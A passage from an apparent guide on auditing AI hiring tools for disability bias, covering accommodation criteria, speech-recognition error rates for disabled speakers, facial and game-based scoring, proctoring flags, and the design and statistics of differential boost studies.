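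It also helps to specify which kind of speed the job requires. Dispatchers need to understand a caller and decide quickly, but O*NET OnLine rates the importance of reaction time, the ability to move quickly in response to a signal, at only 38. A game that rewards fast clicking would therefore be hard to justify even for dispatchers. The profile for claims adjusters omits reaction time but includes perceptual speed, the ability to compare numbers, words or patterns quickly, so the insurer shouldn't assume that speed is irrelevant. If its agents have to settle simple claims while the customer waits on the phone, some speed belongs among the target skills, though agents have minutes to do this rather than the seconds the game allows.

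### Phillips's five questions

The table helps an employer decide what to do when a candidate asks for a change. In 1994 the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips proposed five questions for testers to answer before granting an accommodation. In Lovett's updated version, they are roughly these:

1. Will the accommodation change the test's psychometric properties, such as its reliability and how well it predicts later performance?
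2. Will it compromise the measurement of target skills?
3. Would it also raise the scores of people without disabilities?
4. Can disabled test-takers adapt to the standard conditions?
5. Is the process for deciding about accommodations itself reliable and valid?

Suppose the insurer's candidate with low vision asks for double time on the game.

To find out whether double time changes the game's psychometric properties, the insurer needs results from people who have played with it. It could then check whether their scores are as consistent as ordinary ones, whether the same puzzles remain the hardest, and whether the scores predict good claims work equally well. The vendor may have too few such players to tell. Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Lovett treats standard conditions as the default and wants specific evidence of need before anyone departs from them. Daley, Dollard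 and colleagues, in a monograph on testing disabled job applicants, object that asking how a change will damage a test implies that the unchanged test was sound. They would first ask how valid the test is for a disabled person without accommodation, and note that an ordinary paper test has no validity for a blind applicant. Their starting point seems better for hiring, because the insurer must choose between a score with double time and a standard score that is 8 points too low, and a lack of research on double time doesn't make the standard score more accurate.

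Whether double time compromises a target skill depends on the row for reading speed. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* (Sireci, 2004) recommends defining the construct precisely and then asking subject experts to judge how a change affects it. For the insurer, the experts are experienced agents and their supervisors. If they agree that nobody has to reason about a policy in seconds, extra time doesn't affect the target skill. The auditor should also check whether the game gives a bonus for quick clicks, because doubling the time limit won't restore the points a candidate loses by clicking later than others.

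Extra time may well help non-disabled candidates too. Nester distinguishes power tests, which give everyone time to finish and score them on how many questions they can answer, from speed tests, which have trivially easy questions and a very short limit. Many employment tests are "speeded power" tests, which are supposed to measure ability but don't give a considerable number of people time to attempt every question. Suppose 1,000 candidates play the insurer's game and 620 reach the last puzzle. The other 380 might also have scored higher with more time, so giving extra time only to the candidate with low vision could overcorrect, as it did when she scored 66 with no limit.

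Nester prefers a time limit generous enough that about 95% of all test-takers finish. The employer can then give disabled candidates unlimited time without giving them an undue advantage, and it no longer has to work out how much extra time is fair. Lovett similarly argues that if an accommodation helps everybody, testers should recheck whether it affects a target skill or consider making it a standard feature. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, an article about medical examinations, questions the need for any time limits because they prevent some people from fully considering every question. The insurer would lose some convenience by following this advice, but it probably has no good reason to keep its current limit.

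The question about adapting to standard conditions fits hiring less well. Lovett uses it to separate need from comfort, and suggests that schools consider teaching or treatment before or alongside accommodations, because teaching or treatment can reduce some difficulties. A school may have years to do this, but an employer meets a candidate once and should not prescribe treatment. An employer can more usefully ask whether an accommodation addresses the candidate's particular barrier. The candidate's main difficulty is the small, fast-moving display, so the insurer should offer a larger, slower one before considering extra time, though she may need both. Nester explains that large print takes longer to scan than ordinary print, and cites research by the US Office of Personnel Management which found that visually impaired applicants needed at least double time for questions based on short passages,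 and considerably more for questions involving computation. Only a large testing program has enough candidates for a study like that.

A reliable decision process would give the same answer whichever recruiter handled the request. It should also not favor people who can afford paperwork. Lovett reproduces *New York Times* figures from 2019 showing that 5.8% of American students in schools in the top 1% by income had formal accommodation plans, compared with 1.5% in the bottom 1%. Job candidates may face a similar problem if an employer insists on a recent specialist's report. Nester notes that an employer may ask for reasonable documentation when a disability isn't apparent, but for a change as cheap as a larger display, the insurer could take the candidate's word.

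### Help in the test and help at work

Lovett's warning that accommodated scores may not generalize applies to the request for double time. Suppose the candidate scores 60 with double time and gets the job, but customers on the phone expect quick answers. The insurer would have predicted her performance from a test that gave her more time than the job does. Lovett mentions "flagging", or marking scores earned with an accommodation, as a possible but problematic solution. In hiring, a flag would reveal to the recruiter that the candidate probably has a disability.

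Employers have to accommodate people on the job as well as during the test. According to Nester's account of the ADA, an employer may use a speed test to exclude a disabled applicant only if an essential function of the job requires that speed and the applicant couldn't perform it even with a reasonable accommodation. The proper comparison is therefore between the test with an accommodation and the job with one, as when a candidate uses a screen reader for both.

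This answers much of Lovett's concern, but some help has no workable equivalent on the job. An agent who needs twice as long for every claim might settle four a day when colleagues settle eight, and the law may not oblige the insurer to accept that. But needing double time on a game with a poor display is weak evidence that she would need it on documents she can enlarge. For each accommodation it offers, the insurer should write down the workplace equivalent, and ask the candidate when it isn't obvious.

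Nester advises that if an employer has no effective way to test someone for an ability, and has reason to believe they won't need it on the job, it should change or drop the requirement. Federal guidance quoted in the same guide goes further and suggests judging the skill by other means, such as an interview or work experience. Nester finds it hard to see how this could work when an employer ranks applicants by score. The insurer would have this problem if it ranked candidates by their game scores, but would have less trouble if it only required a passing score.

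### Scores learned from current employees

All of this assumes that someone can list what the tool demands. The designer of a conventional test can usually explain why each question is there. The developers of a machine-learned score often start with hundreds of measurements, called features, such as the length of pauses or the angle of the head. An algorithm then weights the features to best predict some outcome in past data. Pauses can therefore affect the score without anyone having decided that they should, and some features may be combinations of numbers with no everyday name. A language model that marks answers against a written rubric can also be hard to audit, because an answer's wording or fluency may affect the mark even if the rubric doesn't mention it.

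The choice of past data can also cause a problem. The Department of Justice's warning about software that looks for people like current employees applies here because earlier recruiters chose those employees. If those recruiters rejected most applicants who avoided eye contact, steady eye contact will be common among the staff whether or not it helps them do the work.

Suppose the insurer's vendor trains the interview model to distinguish 100 current agents from 100 other applicants. Of the agents, 95 look steadily at the camera and 5 look away. Of the other applicants, 80 look steadily and 20 look away. Among everyone who looks steadily, the share who are agents is

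95 / (95 + 80) = 0.54

and among everyone who looks away it is

5 / (5 + 20) = 0.20

A model using this feature alone would give a candidate who looks away a 20% chance of belonging with the agents, compared with 54% for one who doesn't. The data contains nothing about how well anyone handles claims. The model has learned the old recruiters' preference and will apply it to blind and autistic candidates, among others.

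Training on performance ratings is better because the model then has to distinguish good agents from poor ones, but it does not solve the problem of people missing from the data. Suppose two of the insurer's 500 agents stammer, and both have excellent ratings. Among the other 498, long pauses go with slightly lower ratings, perhaps because some of those agents were unsure of their answers. The model will probably learn to penalize pauses, since two exceptions barely affect its overall accuracy. Testing it on a separate group of current agents won't expose the error if that group also includes hardly anyone who stammers. A vendor can therefore report high accuracy in good faith without any evidence of how well the model works for the candidates it is most likely to misjudge.

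Removing a suspect feature such as eye contact may not be enough, because the model can recover much of the same information from head angle if the vendor keeps that feature. The auditor has to test whether the score still changes when a candidate looks away, regardless of which features the vendor lists.

### What to ask the vendor for

The SIOP (2022) statement on AI hiring and disability, from the American society for work psychologists, refers employers to two sets of professional standards for employment tests, the *Standards* and the society's own *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. It also raises the concern that AI tools may obtain protected or private information without the candidate's consent, which is a good reason to ask what a tool records as well as what it scores. An auditor reviewing the insurer's game and interview would need the following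 from the vendor.

| Request | What it helps the auditor decide |
|---|---|
| The job analysis behind the tool, and a definition of each ability it scores | Whether the vendor studied a job like this one |
| Everything the tool records, and every feature that can affect a score | Which rows the table of demands needs |
| The outcome the model learned to predict, and who supplied it | Whether the model learned good work or past hiring decisions |
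| The numbers of disabled people in the training and validation data, by type of disability, and how the vendor knows | For whom the vendor has any evidence |
| The share of candidates who finish within the time limit | How far a timed test measures speed |
| Results under each accommodation setting, with the number of people behind them | Whether "accommodation" is more than a label on a menu |
| Scores recalculated without the features marked as access skills | How much those features matter at the employer's pass mark |
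| A test account, with the version number of the model | Whether the vendor's description matches the tool's behavior |

"We don't collect disability data" is a reasonable answer given the limits on asking about it, but the auditor should record it as an absence of evidence, not as a sign that the tool is fair. Vendors may also refuse to disclose features as trade secrets. With a test account, the auditor can get around some of these obstacles by having one person record the same answer twice, in the same words and at the same pace, looking at the camera the first time and away from it the second. If the score falls by more than it does between two identical recordings, the result is being affected by eye contact or something closely tied to it, and the insurer has already marked eye contact as a skill its claims agents don't need.

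## How speech, video, games and proctoring can score the disability

Comparing two recordings can show that looking away lowers a score, but not how the software produced the lower score. An automated interview score usually comes from several programs run in sequence, and a disability can affect the output each one passes to the next.

### From the recording to the pass mark

Suppose an applicant for the insurer's job has dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by a condition such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. In the recorded interview, she has to explain to a customer why a policy doesn't cover a loss. The software scores answers from 0 to 100, and the insurer advances anyone who scores at least 60. Experienced agents reading an exact transcript of her answer would give it 64.

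The software first has to record the answer. The insurer allows two minutes, which is enough for 300 words at 150 words a minute. A candidate who speaks 80 words a minute can say only 160, so she may run out of time before she reaches her main point. If the software stops recording after a few seconds of silence, it may also cut off someone with a stammer during a block, when no sound comes out.

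Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text. If it writes "detectable" where she said "deductible", every later stage uses the wrong word. Some newer models process the audio directly, so the auditor may have no transcript to check.

Next, the software extracts features, such as the number of insurance terms and the length of the pauses. The mistaken word lowers her count of insurance terms. The software may measure her pauses correctly but still penalize her for them, even though the job doesn't require her to speak without pausing.

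A scoring model combines the features. *Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation*, for example, tests whether speech recognition and text analysis together can reproduce the scores that people give to recorded answers, and whether the computer's scores predict job performance. Agreement with human raters is useful evidence, but if the raters marked people down for slow speech, a model that reproduces their scores will do the same.

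Finally, the employer applies a pass mark. Suppose the transcription errors cost the applicant 5 points and the pauses another 3:

64 − 5 − 3 = 56

The candidate fails with a score of 56, although someone whose answer deserved 75 would still pass after losing as many points. The insurer sees only the score. An auditor could find out how many points she lost to transcription errors by giving the scoring model a corrected transcript.

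### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Researchers need an accurate reference transcript to count the words spoken. For *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), several analysts corrected the software's transcripts by hand, then compared the two versions word by word.

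Suppose the applicant says, "I would call the customer first and explain the decision", which is ten words. The software writes, "I would the custom first and then explain the decision". It has replaced "customer" with "custom", left out "call" and added "then":

(1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.30

The word error rate is 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

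The measure counts every word error equally, regardless of its effect on the meaning. If the software had left out "the" both times, the rate would have been 20%, but the answer would still have made sense. A single added "not" after "would" would have produced a rate of only 10%, yet made the answer sound like a refusal to call the customer. An auditor should therefore read some of the transcripts as well as calculate the rate.

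### How well software transcribes disabled speakers

Four studies measured speech recognition for disabled people. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested commercial services on recordings of people with dysarthria. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of dysarthric speech. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested models on interviews with people who stutter. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's Alexa with spoken commands from deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

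| Study | Speech sample | Systems | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsayegh and Masood | 8 people with dysarthria, 732 utterances | 8 commercial services in September 2025 | Mild: 0.9–7.6%; moderate: 17.7–31.6%; severe: 51.8–68.8% |
| Moure and colleagues | 437 people with dysarthria, 11,218 utterances | 25 systems, before any extra training | 13.4% for the best |
| Toyin and colleagues | 3,430 samples of stuttered speech | 11 open-source models | 13.9% for the best, compared with the words the speakers intended |
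| DeVries and colleagues | 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing people | Alexa | 0% for ten people; 0.6–30.9% for eight; 100% for two |

Alsayegh and Masood give a benchmark error rate of less than 5% for typical speech. Several speech recognition services did better than that with mild dysarthria, so an applicant whose speech is only slightly affected may get a nearly perfect transcript. Every service had an error rate above 50% for severe dysarthria. Among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average across services ranged from 49% to 78%. The recordings came from head-mounted microphones, and a laptop in a noisy home would probably produce worse results.

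Newer models have narrowed the gap. On the recordings that Moure and colleagues used, an older model called Wav2Vec2 had an error rate of 39.3%, about three times that of the best current system. The researchers also trained a model called Voxtral on dysarthric speech, which cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data. An interview vendor with suitable recordings could try the same thing. Telling a model the speaker's diagnosis made little difference or made the transcripts worse, so an employer can't expect to solve the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt.

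Other instructions can help in particular cases. Alsayegh and Masood found that GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric English into another language. Instructing it to transcribe the words exactly in English reduced its error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, but a transcript with that many errors is still a poor basis for rejecting a candidate.

A transcript of stuttered speech can be checked against either the speaker's exact words or the words they intended. If someone says "I I want to go", only the verbatim version keeps the repeated "I". In the study by Toyin and colleagues, the model that came closest to the verbatim version had an error rate of 17.2% against that version and 27.4% against the intended words. An auditor who receives a single error rate from a vendor needs to know which version the vendor used.

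In an interview about handling claims, the words the candidate intended are usually what matters. Even the model that best transcribed intended words turned one speaker's "I had therapy", spoken with several repetitions, into "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." A verbatim transcript would avoid that error, but a scoring model might then treat the repetitions as a sign of a poor explanation, so a candidate who stammers can lose points even when the transcript is accurate.

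The results for deaf speakers show how little an average can reveal. The two people whom Alexa couldn't understand at all would by themselves bring the average for the group of 20 to 10%:

(2 × 100%) / 20 = 10%

A vendor reporting an average of 10% might therefore have a product that works perfectly for most people and fails completely for a few. One participant in DeVries and colleagues' study struggled with Alexa but reported being understood by hearing co-workers in a government job. This supports listing "speech that a listener can follow" and "speech that software can transcribe" in separate rows of the insurer's table of demands. Participants gave short commands and could repeat them as often as they liked, so the study may understate the difficulty of a long interview answer.

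Human listeners make mistakes too. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, eight untrained people transcribed recordings of three patients with dysarthria, and speech recognition software did about as well. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that a recruiter who watches the recording will understand every word. In a live conversation, though, a recruiter can ask the candidate to repeat something.

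All these figures measure errors in transcripts, not points lost on a hiring test. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) raises the related concern that speech recognition may be less accurate for some demographic groups in interviews scored by software. A transcript with many errors will probably lower a disabled candidate's score, but the size of the effect depends on the scoring model. A language model may correctly read "custom" as "customer", but it has little chance of recovering "therapy" from "the tape, the tape, the repeat". The insurer therefore has to measure the effect on its own scores.

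### Software that labels faces

Interview software may also analyze the candidate's face. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organization, included such a system in *Screened Out*, a study of digital hiring tests. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) recruited 17 disabled people. Eleven were looking for hourly work or likely to do so, and six were lawyers or law students. Seven had cognitive disabilities, seven had vision disabilities and six had difficulty walking; many had more than one disability. Between November 2023 and May 2024, participants tried up to eight simulated assessments and discussed them in one-hour interviews. The research also appeared in 2026 as *Disqualified by Disability*, so an auditor shouldn't count the two publications as separate evidence.

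Fourteen participants completed the video interview, each recording nine answers. For every answer, the software chose one label from "happy", "neutral", "disgust", "angry", "sad" and "surprise". It labeled 40% of the answers neutral, 18% angry and 17% surprise. Only one participant ever received the label "happy", for two answers, and the software labeled that person's other seven answers "disgust". As a share of all the recordings, the happy answers made up

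2 / (14 × 9) = 0.016

or 1.6%. This looks bad for the software, but the researchers had no labels for non-disabled people answering the same questions. Most people may look fairly serious when they talk to a webcam about work. The study also didn't measure how much the labels would change an employer's overall score.

There is still good reason to expect errors for particular candidates. One participant had a severe facial disfigurement from a gunshot and couldn't really smile or frown. Another pointed out that blind people might not know how to keep smiling. Several participants worried that software would misread autistic people's expressions. A gaze score could also be wrong for someone with damaged central vision who sees a face best by looking slightly to one side of it. These are plausible inferences about hiring scores, and the insurer could test them by comparing scores with and without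 the facial features. But since its claims agents work by phone and in writing, it would be simpler to switch off the face analysis.

The CDT study also included a test like Emotify, in which participants had to identify emotions in photographs. Two participants couldn't complete it, and the other 15 had an average accuracy of 31.2 out of 100. Autistic participants objected that in real life they could use social context to work out how someone felt. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the low average was due to disability.

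### Timed games

The lowest scores in the CDT study came from a mental arithmetic game, in which participants had to evaluate and click on moving equations in different parts of the screen. Seven of the 17 participants couldn't complete it. Nine of the ten who did scored below the fifth percentile. By definition, only about 5% of the group used to set the percentiles should score that low.

Nine such scores out of ten are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the results don't prove that disability caused all of them. The people used to set the percentiles may have been practiced test-takers, and the participants may have scored low because they were tired, had no job at stake, or weren't good at arithmetic. Luria and colleagues also used test-preparation websites and couldn't confirm that employers' versions were identical. The study therefore found a severe problem with simulated scores,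 and we can only infer that candidates would have the same problem with a real employer's test.

The evidence is more direct where a disability prevented someone from using the game. Only one participant with a vision disability could complete an attention test that required quickly judging whether pictures pointed left or right. Only two completed the arithmetic game, and they scored in the first and third percentiles. Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers couldn't interpret the assessments. One blind participant played a balloon-inflating game by using software to recognize on-screen text and then simulating mouse clicks. The participant called this an intermediate to advanced technique, so the result may have depended on skill with a screen reader as well as on the trait the game was meant to measure.

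Motor impairments can reduce a score even when the player sees and understands everything. Suppose the insurer's game requires 40 clicks in 180 seconds, and a tremor adds 0.6 seconds to each click:

40 × 0.6 = 24 seconds

The candidate has 156 seconds for everything else. If the scoring also rewards fast clicks, the same tremor lowers the candidate's score a second time. This example shows how a candidate could lose points, but measuring the usual loss would require data from people with motor impairments.

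Collecting click data before a job offer, like collecting response times, may amount to an unlawful inquiry about disability. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government consultation, warns that disability is increasingly easy to detect from data such as mouse movements.

Seven participants with cognitive disabilities took an apparently untimed test of judgment at work, which had 18 scenarios with four possible actions each. One couldn't complete it and four scored in the bottom quarter, but the other two reached the 67th and 72nd percentiles. Participants complained about crowded screens and irrelevant details. These features could plausibly lower the scores of people with attention impairments, though the category "cognitive disability" is too broad to establish that. An employer should check whether attention is a target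 skill for the job.

### Alerts about cheating

Proctoring software can harm a candidate without changing the score. It may flag someone who looks away, moves unusually, leaves the camera's view or has another voice in the room. A candidate with low vision may lean so close to the screen that her face is out of view. Someone with tics may move repeatedly, and the software may classify a screen reader's speech as a person giving answers.

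The tools that disabled people use to get around inaccessible pages may also look suspicious. A participant in Imteyaz and colleagues' study of blind and low-vision job seekers described photographing the computer screen so that an AI app could locate the cursor. Proctoring software might treat the phone, or the CDT participant's simulated mouse clicks, as evidence of cheating.

These are inferences from what such software looks for, not measured effects on hiring. To measure the effect, an employer would need to compare how often the software flags disabled and non-disabled people, then find out what recruiters do with the alerts. Suppose the insurer's software flags 49 of the 980 candidates without low vision, or 5%, and 8 of the 20 candidates with it, or 40%. The overall rate would look modest:

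(49 + 8) / 1,000 = 0.057

Most of the 57 alerts would be for people without low vision, so a recruiter reviewing them might notice nothing wrong. The eight candidates with low vision may suffer only a delay if someone reviews each recording fairly, but if the system automatically discards flagged scores, all eight are eliminated regardless of how well they reasoned.

### What job seekers can and can't tell an auditor

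Imteyaz and colleagues interviewed 17 people between June and September 2024, for about an hour each on average. They found participants through local organizations, social media and personal referrals. Seven had jobs and ten did not.

The study found that AI misrepresented people's professional identities, but its detailed examples come largely from tools that job seekers use themselves. One participant said that LinkedIn's profile-writing feature kept claiming she could program in languages she didn't know. Others received unsuitable job recommendations. These errors can hurt an application, but they don't show that an employer's screening software made the same mistakes.

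Participants also believed that employers' software rejected people for using the wrong keywords. Some put job descriptions into a word-cloud generator or asked ChatGPT which terms to include, while others avoided AI and relied on personal contacts. Participants couldn't see why they had been turned down, so their beliefs about the cause remain hypotheses, though some are easy to test. For example, one participant feared that software would exclude everyone who answered that they didn't drive. The insurer could check whether its application form does this and remove any such rule, since its agents work by phone and in writing.

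In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) used focus groups and interviews to study 19 disabled people's views of AI-scored video interviews. Participants objected that the systems favored conventional behavior, gave candidates too little information and intruded on their privacy. Only nine of the 19 had completed such an interview, so the findings reflect both experience and expectations.

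Interviews like these are good at finding barriers and explaining how they arise, which can help an auditor decide what to test, but they can't establish how common the barriers are. In the CDT study, 9 of 17 people (53%) had at least one test they couldn't complete because of a disability. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of disabled job seekers, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The uncertainty is greater because they were volunteers with a deliberately varied mix of disabilities. The people Imteyaz and colleagues interviewed were relatively comfortable with technology, and four hadn't applied for any jobs in the past year.

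The American Foundation for the Blind reports that about a third of participants in one of its studies had difficulty accessing job applications and screening assessments. That figure is closer to an estimate of frequency, but it covers many kinds of difficulty and doesn't measure how many people missed out on a job as a result.

### When automation helps

Some disabled candidates prefer parts of an automated process. Participants in the CDT study said that taking a test at home could reduce stress and that recorded interviews gave them time to prepare answers. One noted that shift workers could record answers whenever they were free. Others disliked having nobody to respond to, and one compared it to talking to oneself.

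Typing or choosing answers on a screen can help people whose speech the software doesn't recognize. When DeVries and colleagues asked deaf and hard-of-hearing participants which way of controlling Alexa was easiest, 45% chose a touchscreen with AI-generated suggestions, 35% chose their own speech and 20% chose having another person repeat their commands. But more than half reacted negatively to touch as an alternative to speech, and the three methods' usability scores did not differ significantly. The study tested household commands, so it supports written interviews only indirectly. Writing also wouldn't suit everyone. A deaf participant in the CDT study said that English was a second language and that signing would convey tone more accurately.

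An employer can keep the convenience of an automated interview without using an automated score. In the large field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions, even when an AI had asked the questions. Some applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer. The insurer could offer its applicant with dysarthria a similar choice, or let her answer in writing. Either way, an experienced agent could judge the content of her answers.

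## How to run a differential boost study on a screening tool

The CDT participants' low game scores were hard to interpret because nobody without a disability had played the same games. A differential boost study provides that comparison by testing both groups with and without the same accommodation. *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores* (Cawthon, Ho et al., 2009) traces the idea to S. E. Phillips, who asked, as one of five questions, whether an accommodation would also raise the scores of people without disabilities.

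### The two-by-two design

Suppose the insurer wants to know what extra time does to scores on its reasoning game. It recruits 100 disabled volunteers and 100 others. Within each group, a computer randomly assigns half the people to the standard time limit and half to a longer one, which makes four cells of 50. The average scores are:

| | Standard time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled volunteers | 42 | 49 | 7 |
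| Other volunteers | 50 | 52 | 2 |

The differential boost is the difference between the two gains:

boost = (disabled accommodated − disabled standard) − (others accommodated − others standard)

(49 − 42) − (52 − 50) = 5

Since the game's standard deviation is 10, the boost is half a standard deviation.

Subtracting the other volunteers' gain removes the benefit that extra time gives anyone, such as a chance to check answers. The remaining 5 points are the extra benefit to disabled volunteers. This calculation assumes that the general benefit is the same in both groups, which may be wrong. If the disabled volunteers had less experience with puzzles, for example, they might need more time for that reason. The auditor should therefore ask all volunteers about their education and experience with similar games.

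Random assignment matters because the people who get extra time in ordinary hiring are the ones who asked for it. They may have more severe disabilities than those who didn't ask, or they may just know their rights better. If the insurer compared these two sets of applicants, it couldn't separate the effect of extra time from those differences. Random assignment makes the people with and without extra time similar on average. But nobody can randomly assign disability, so the 8-point gap between people with and without disabilities under standard conditions could have many causes.

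Under the strict form of the interaction hypothesis, a valid accommodation helps the people who need it and does little or nothing for anyone else. The National Research Council describes a weaker form, in which the people who need the accommodation only have to gain more than the others. The insurer's result clearly satisfies only the weaker form.

### Choosing the accommodation and the volunteers

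Before collecting any data, the auditor should write a plan that specifies the exact accommodation (for example, double the time limit with the display and the bonus for quick clicks unchanged), the disabilities under study, the score to analyze and the smallest boost that would matter to the employer. Otherwise it's too easy to try several groups and scores and report only the best result. The vendor should keep the same version of the tool running throughout the study.

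A single accommodation rarely suits everyone, so some researchers choose accommodations for each person. *The effects and perceived consequences of testing accommodations* (Elliott, Kratochwill and colleagues, 2009) studied 218 fourth-grade students, 73 of whom had disabilities. Teachers recommended accommodations for each disabled student, typically 10 to 12. The researchers randomly assigned the other students to receive no accommodations, a standard package of three, or those their own teachers recommended, about five on average.

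This resembles what happens in a school, but it makes the boost harder to calculate. Disabled students received about twice as many changes as non-disabled students whose teachers had chosen for them, so a larger gain could come partly from a larger package. An earlier study by Schulte and colleagues, which Elliott and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by pairing each disabled student with a non-disabled one and giving both the same accommodations. The insurer could do the same, so that if a volunteer with low vision chooses large yellow shapes on a black background, her partner plays that version too. The insurer still couldn't tell from a study of packages which change helped, so it may need a second study if one of the changes is expensive or might alter the construct.

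Real applicants would be the most relevant people to test, but the insurer can't easily use them. It may not ask applicants about disability before making an offer, and it can't refuse someone a reasonable accommodation just because a computer assigned them to the standard version. It will probably have to pay volunteers who aren't applying for its jobs, and it should keep their results away from recruiters.

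Volunteers may behave differently from applicants. *Determining the Appropriateness of Extended Time Accommodations in Standardized Cognitive Ability Testing* (Furlano, Goodrich and colleagues, 2021) reports two boost studies on a practice version of the Canadian military's aptitude test. The first used trainees who had already joined the forces. The second used university students, who received cash or course credit and could win one of three $100 prizes if they scored in the top 10%. A small chance of $100 is a weaker incentive than a job, and a volunteer who gives up when the puzzles get hard won't use the extra time. The study may therefore underestimate how much the extra time would help a determined applicant. The insurer could reduce this problem by recruiting people who are looking for similar work and paying them partly by score.

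Furlano and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier published experiments or data that directly addressed accommodations in employment testing, so an auditor has few studies to copy.

Some disabled volunteers may be unable to finish the standard version, as happened to seven of the 17 participants in the CDT's arithmetic game. If the auditor drops them, the study loses the people with the largest barriers, and if the auditor scores them as zero, the boost will depend mostly on that arbitrary choice. It's better to report how many people in each cell couldn't finish, separately from the average score of those who could. The averages still need careful interpretation because the accommodated cell will include people who couldn't have finished the standard version.

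### How many people the study needs

Another 200 volunteers would have produced a somewhat different boost. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. If each cell contains n people, the squared standard error of each cell's average is SD²/n. The boost combines four averages, and their squared standard errors add up, so its own standard error is

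√(4 × SD² / n) = 2 × SD / √n

With 50 people per cell, this is

2 × 10 / √50 = 2.83

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

5 ± 1.96 × 2.83 = 5 ± 5.5

The interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5. After testing 200 people, the insurer still can't rule out that extra time gives disabled candidates no special benefit, or that it gives them a benefit of a full standard deviation.

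The chance that a study will detect a true effect of a particular size is called its power. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To achieve this, the true boost has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the interval to exclude zero, plus 0.84 to allow for an unlucky sample. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of people needed in each cell:

n = (2.8 × 2 × SD / boost)²

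n = (2.8 × 2 × 10 / 5)² = 125

That makes 500 people, 250 of whom must be disabled. With 50 per cell, the study would have only about a 42% chance of detecting a true boost of 5 points. Detecting a boost of 2.5 points would take four times as many people, or about 2,000.

Non-disabled volunteers are usually easier to recruit, and adding more of them helps up to a point. When the groups differ in size, the standard error is

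SD × √(2/n₁ + 2/n₂)

where n₁ is the number of disabled people per cell and n₂ is the number of others. If the insurer keeps 50 disabled volunteers per cell but raises the others to 200, the margin falls from 5.5 points to 4.4. An unlimited supply of non-disabled volunteers would reduce it only to 3.9, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of disabled people.

### Testing each person twice

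The insurer can save a great deal of recruiting by having each volunteer play both versions. People differ widely in how well they reason, and in the ordinary design those differences add noise to every average. Comparing a person with herself removes most of it. If r is the correlation between scores on the two versions, the standard deviation of individual gains is

SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.8, this is

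10 × √(2 × 0.2) = 6.32

The number needed in each group for 80% power is then

2 × (2.8 × 6.32 / 5)² = 25

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to about 26 per group, so the insurer would need 52 people instead of 500. The size of this reduction depends on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 63 people per group, so a short pilot to estimate the correlation is worthwhile.

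These figures don't account for practice effects. People often do better on their second attempt at a game, whichever version they play. Suppose everyone plays the standard version first, and practice adds 3 points for non-disabled volunteers but 6 for those with low vision, who spent much of the first attempt finding things on the screen. The measured differential boost will then be 3 points too high.

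The usual solution is to randomize the order, so that half of each group starts with the accommodated version, and to use different puzzles of equal difficulty for the two versions. Schulte and colleagues gave students two parallel forms of a test in random order. Elliott and colleagues had the students who received accommodations alternate between accommodated and standard tasks, and randomized both the starting condition and the order of the tasks within each subject.

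Random order can't correct for every kind of practice effect. A volunteer who learns the game on a large, slow display may then do better on the small, fast one than a new candidate would, which would make the accommodation look less useful than it is. The auditor can check for this by analyzing only first attempts, which form an ordinary two-by-two study. This estimate will be much less precise, but a large difference from the full result would be a warning of this bias.

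A boost study of extra time can measure both scores in one sitting. In their first boost study, Furlano and colleagues had everyone begin each part of the test with a blue pen and switch to a red one when the normal time ran out. The blue answers gave the score at the normal limit, and the blue and red answers together gave the score with 50% more time. The insurer's game could do this without pens because it records when each player solves each puzzle.

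This design is remarkably precise. Only 24 of the 122 trainees reported a learning disability or an attention disorder. But the published figures imply that individual gains had a standard deviation of only about 2 points on the 60-question test, so the margin of error for the boost was roughly

1.96 × 2 × √(1/24 + 1/98) = 0.9

or less than one question. Its weakness is that people who know they will get more time may work more slowly from the start. Their blue score would then be lower than it would have been under a real time limit, which would exaggerate the benefit of extra time. Furlano and colleagues raised this concern about their first study and changed the procedure in the second. The single-sitting method is also limited to changes in time. To test a different display, the insurer would have to have people play twice or use separate groups.

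### Interpreting the four averages

Results tend to fall into four patterns, although random error can make one look like another.

| Pattern | Disabled volunteers | Others | Boost | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only disabled people gain | 42 to 49 | 50 to 50 | 7 | Check for a ceiling, then check what the accommodated scores mean |
| Both gain, disabled people more | 42 to 49 | 50 to 52 | 5 | Consider giving everyone the change |
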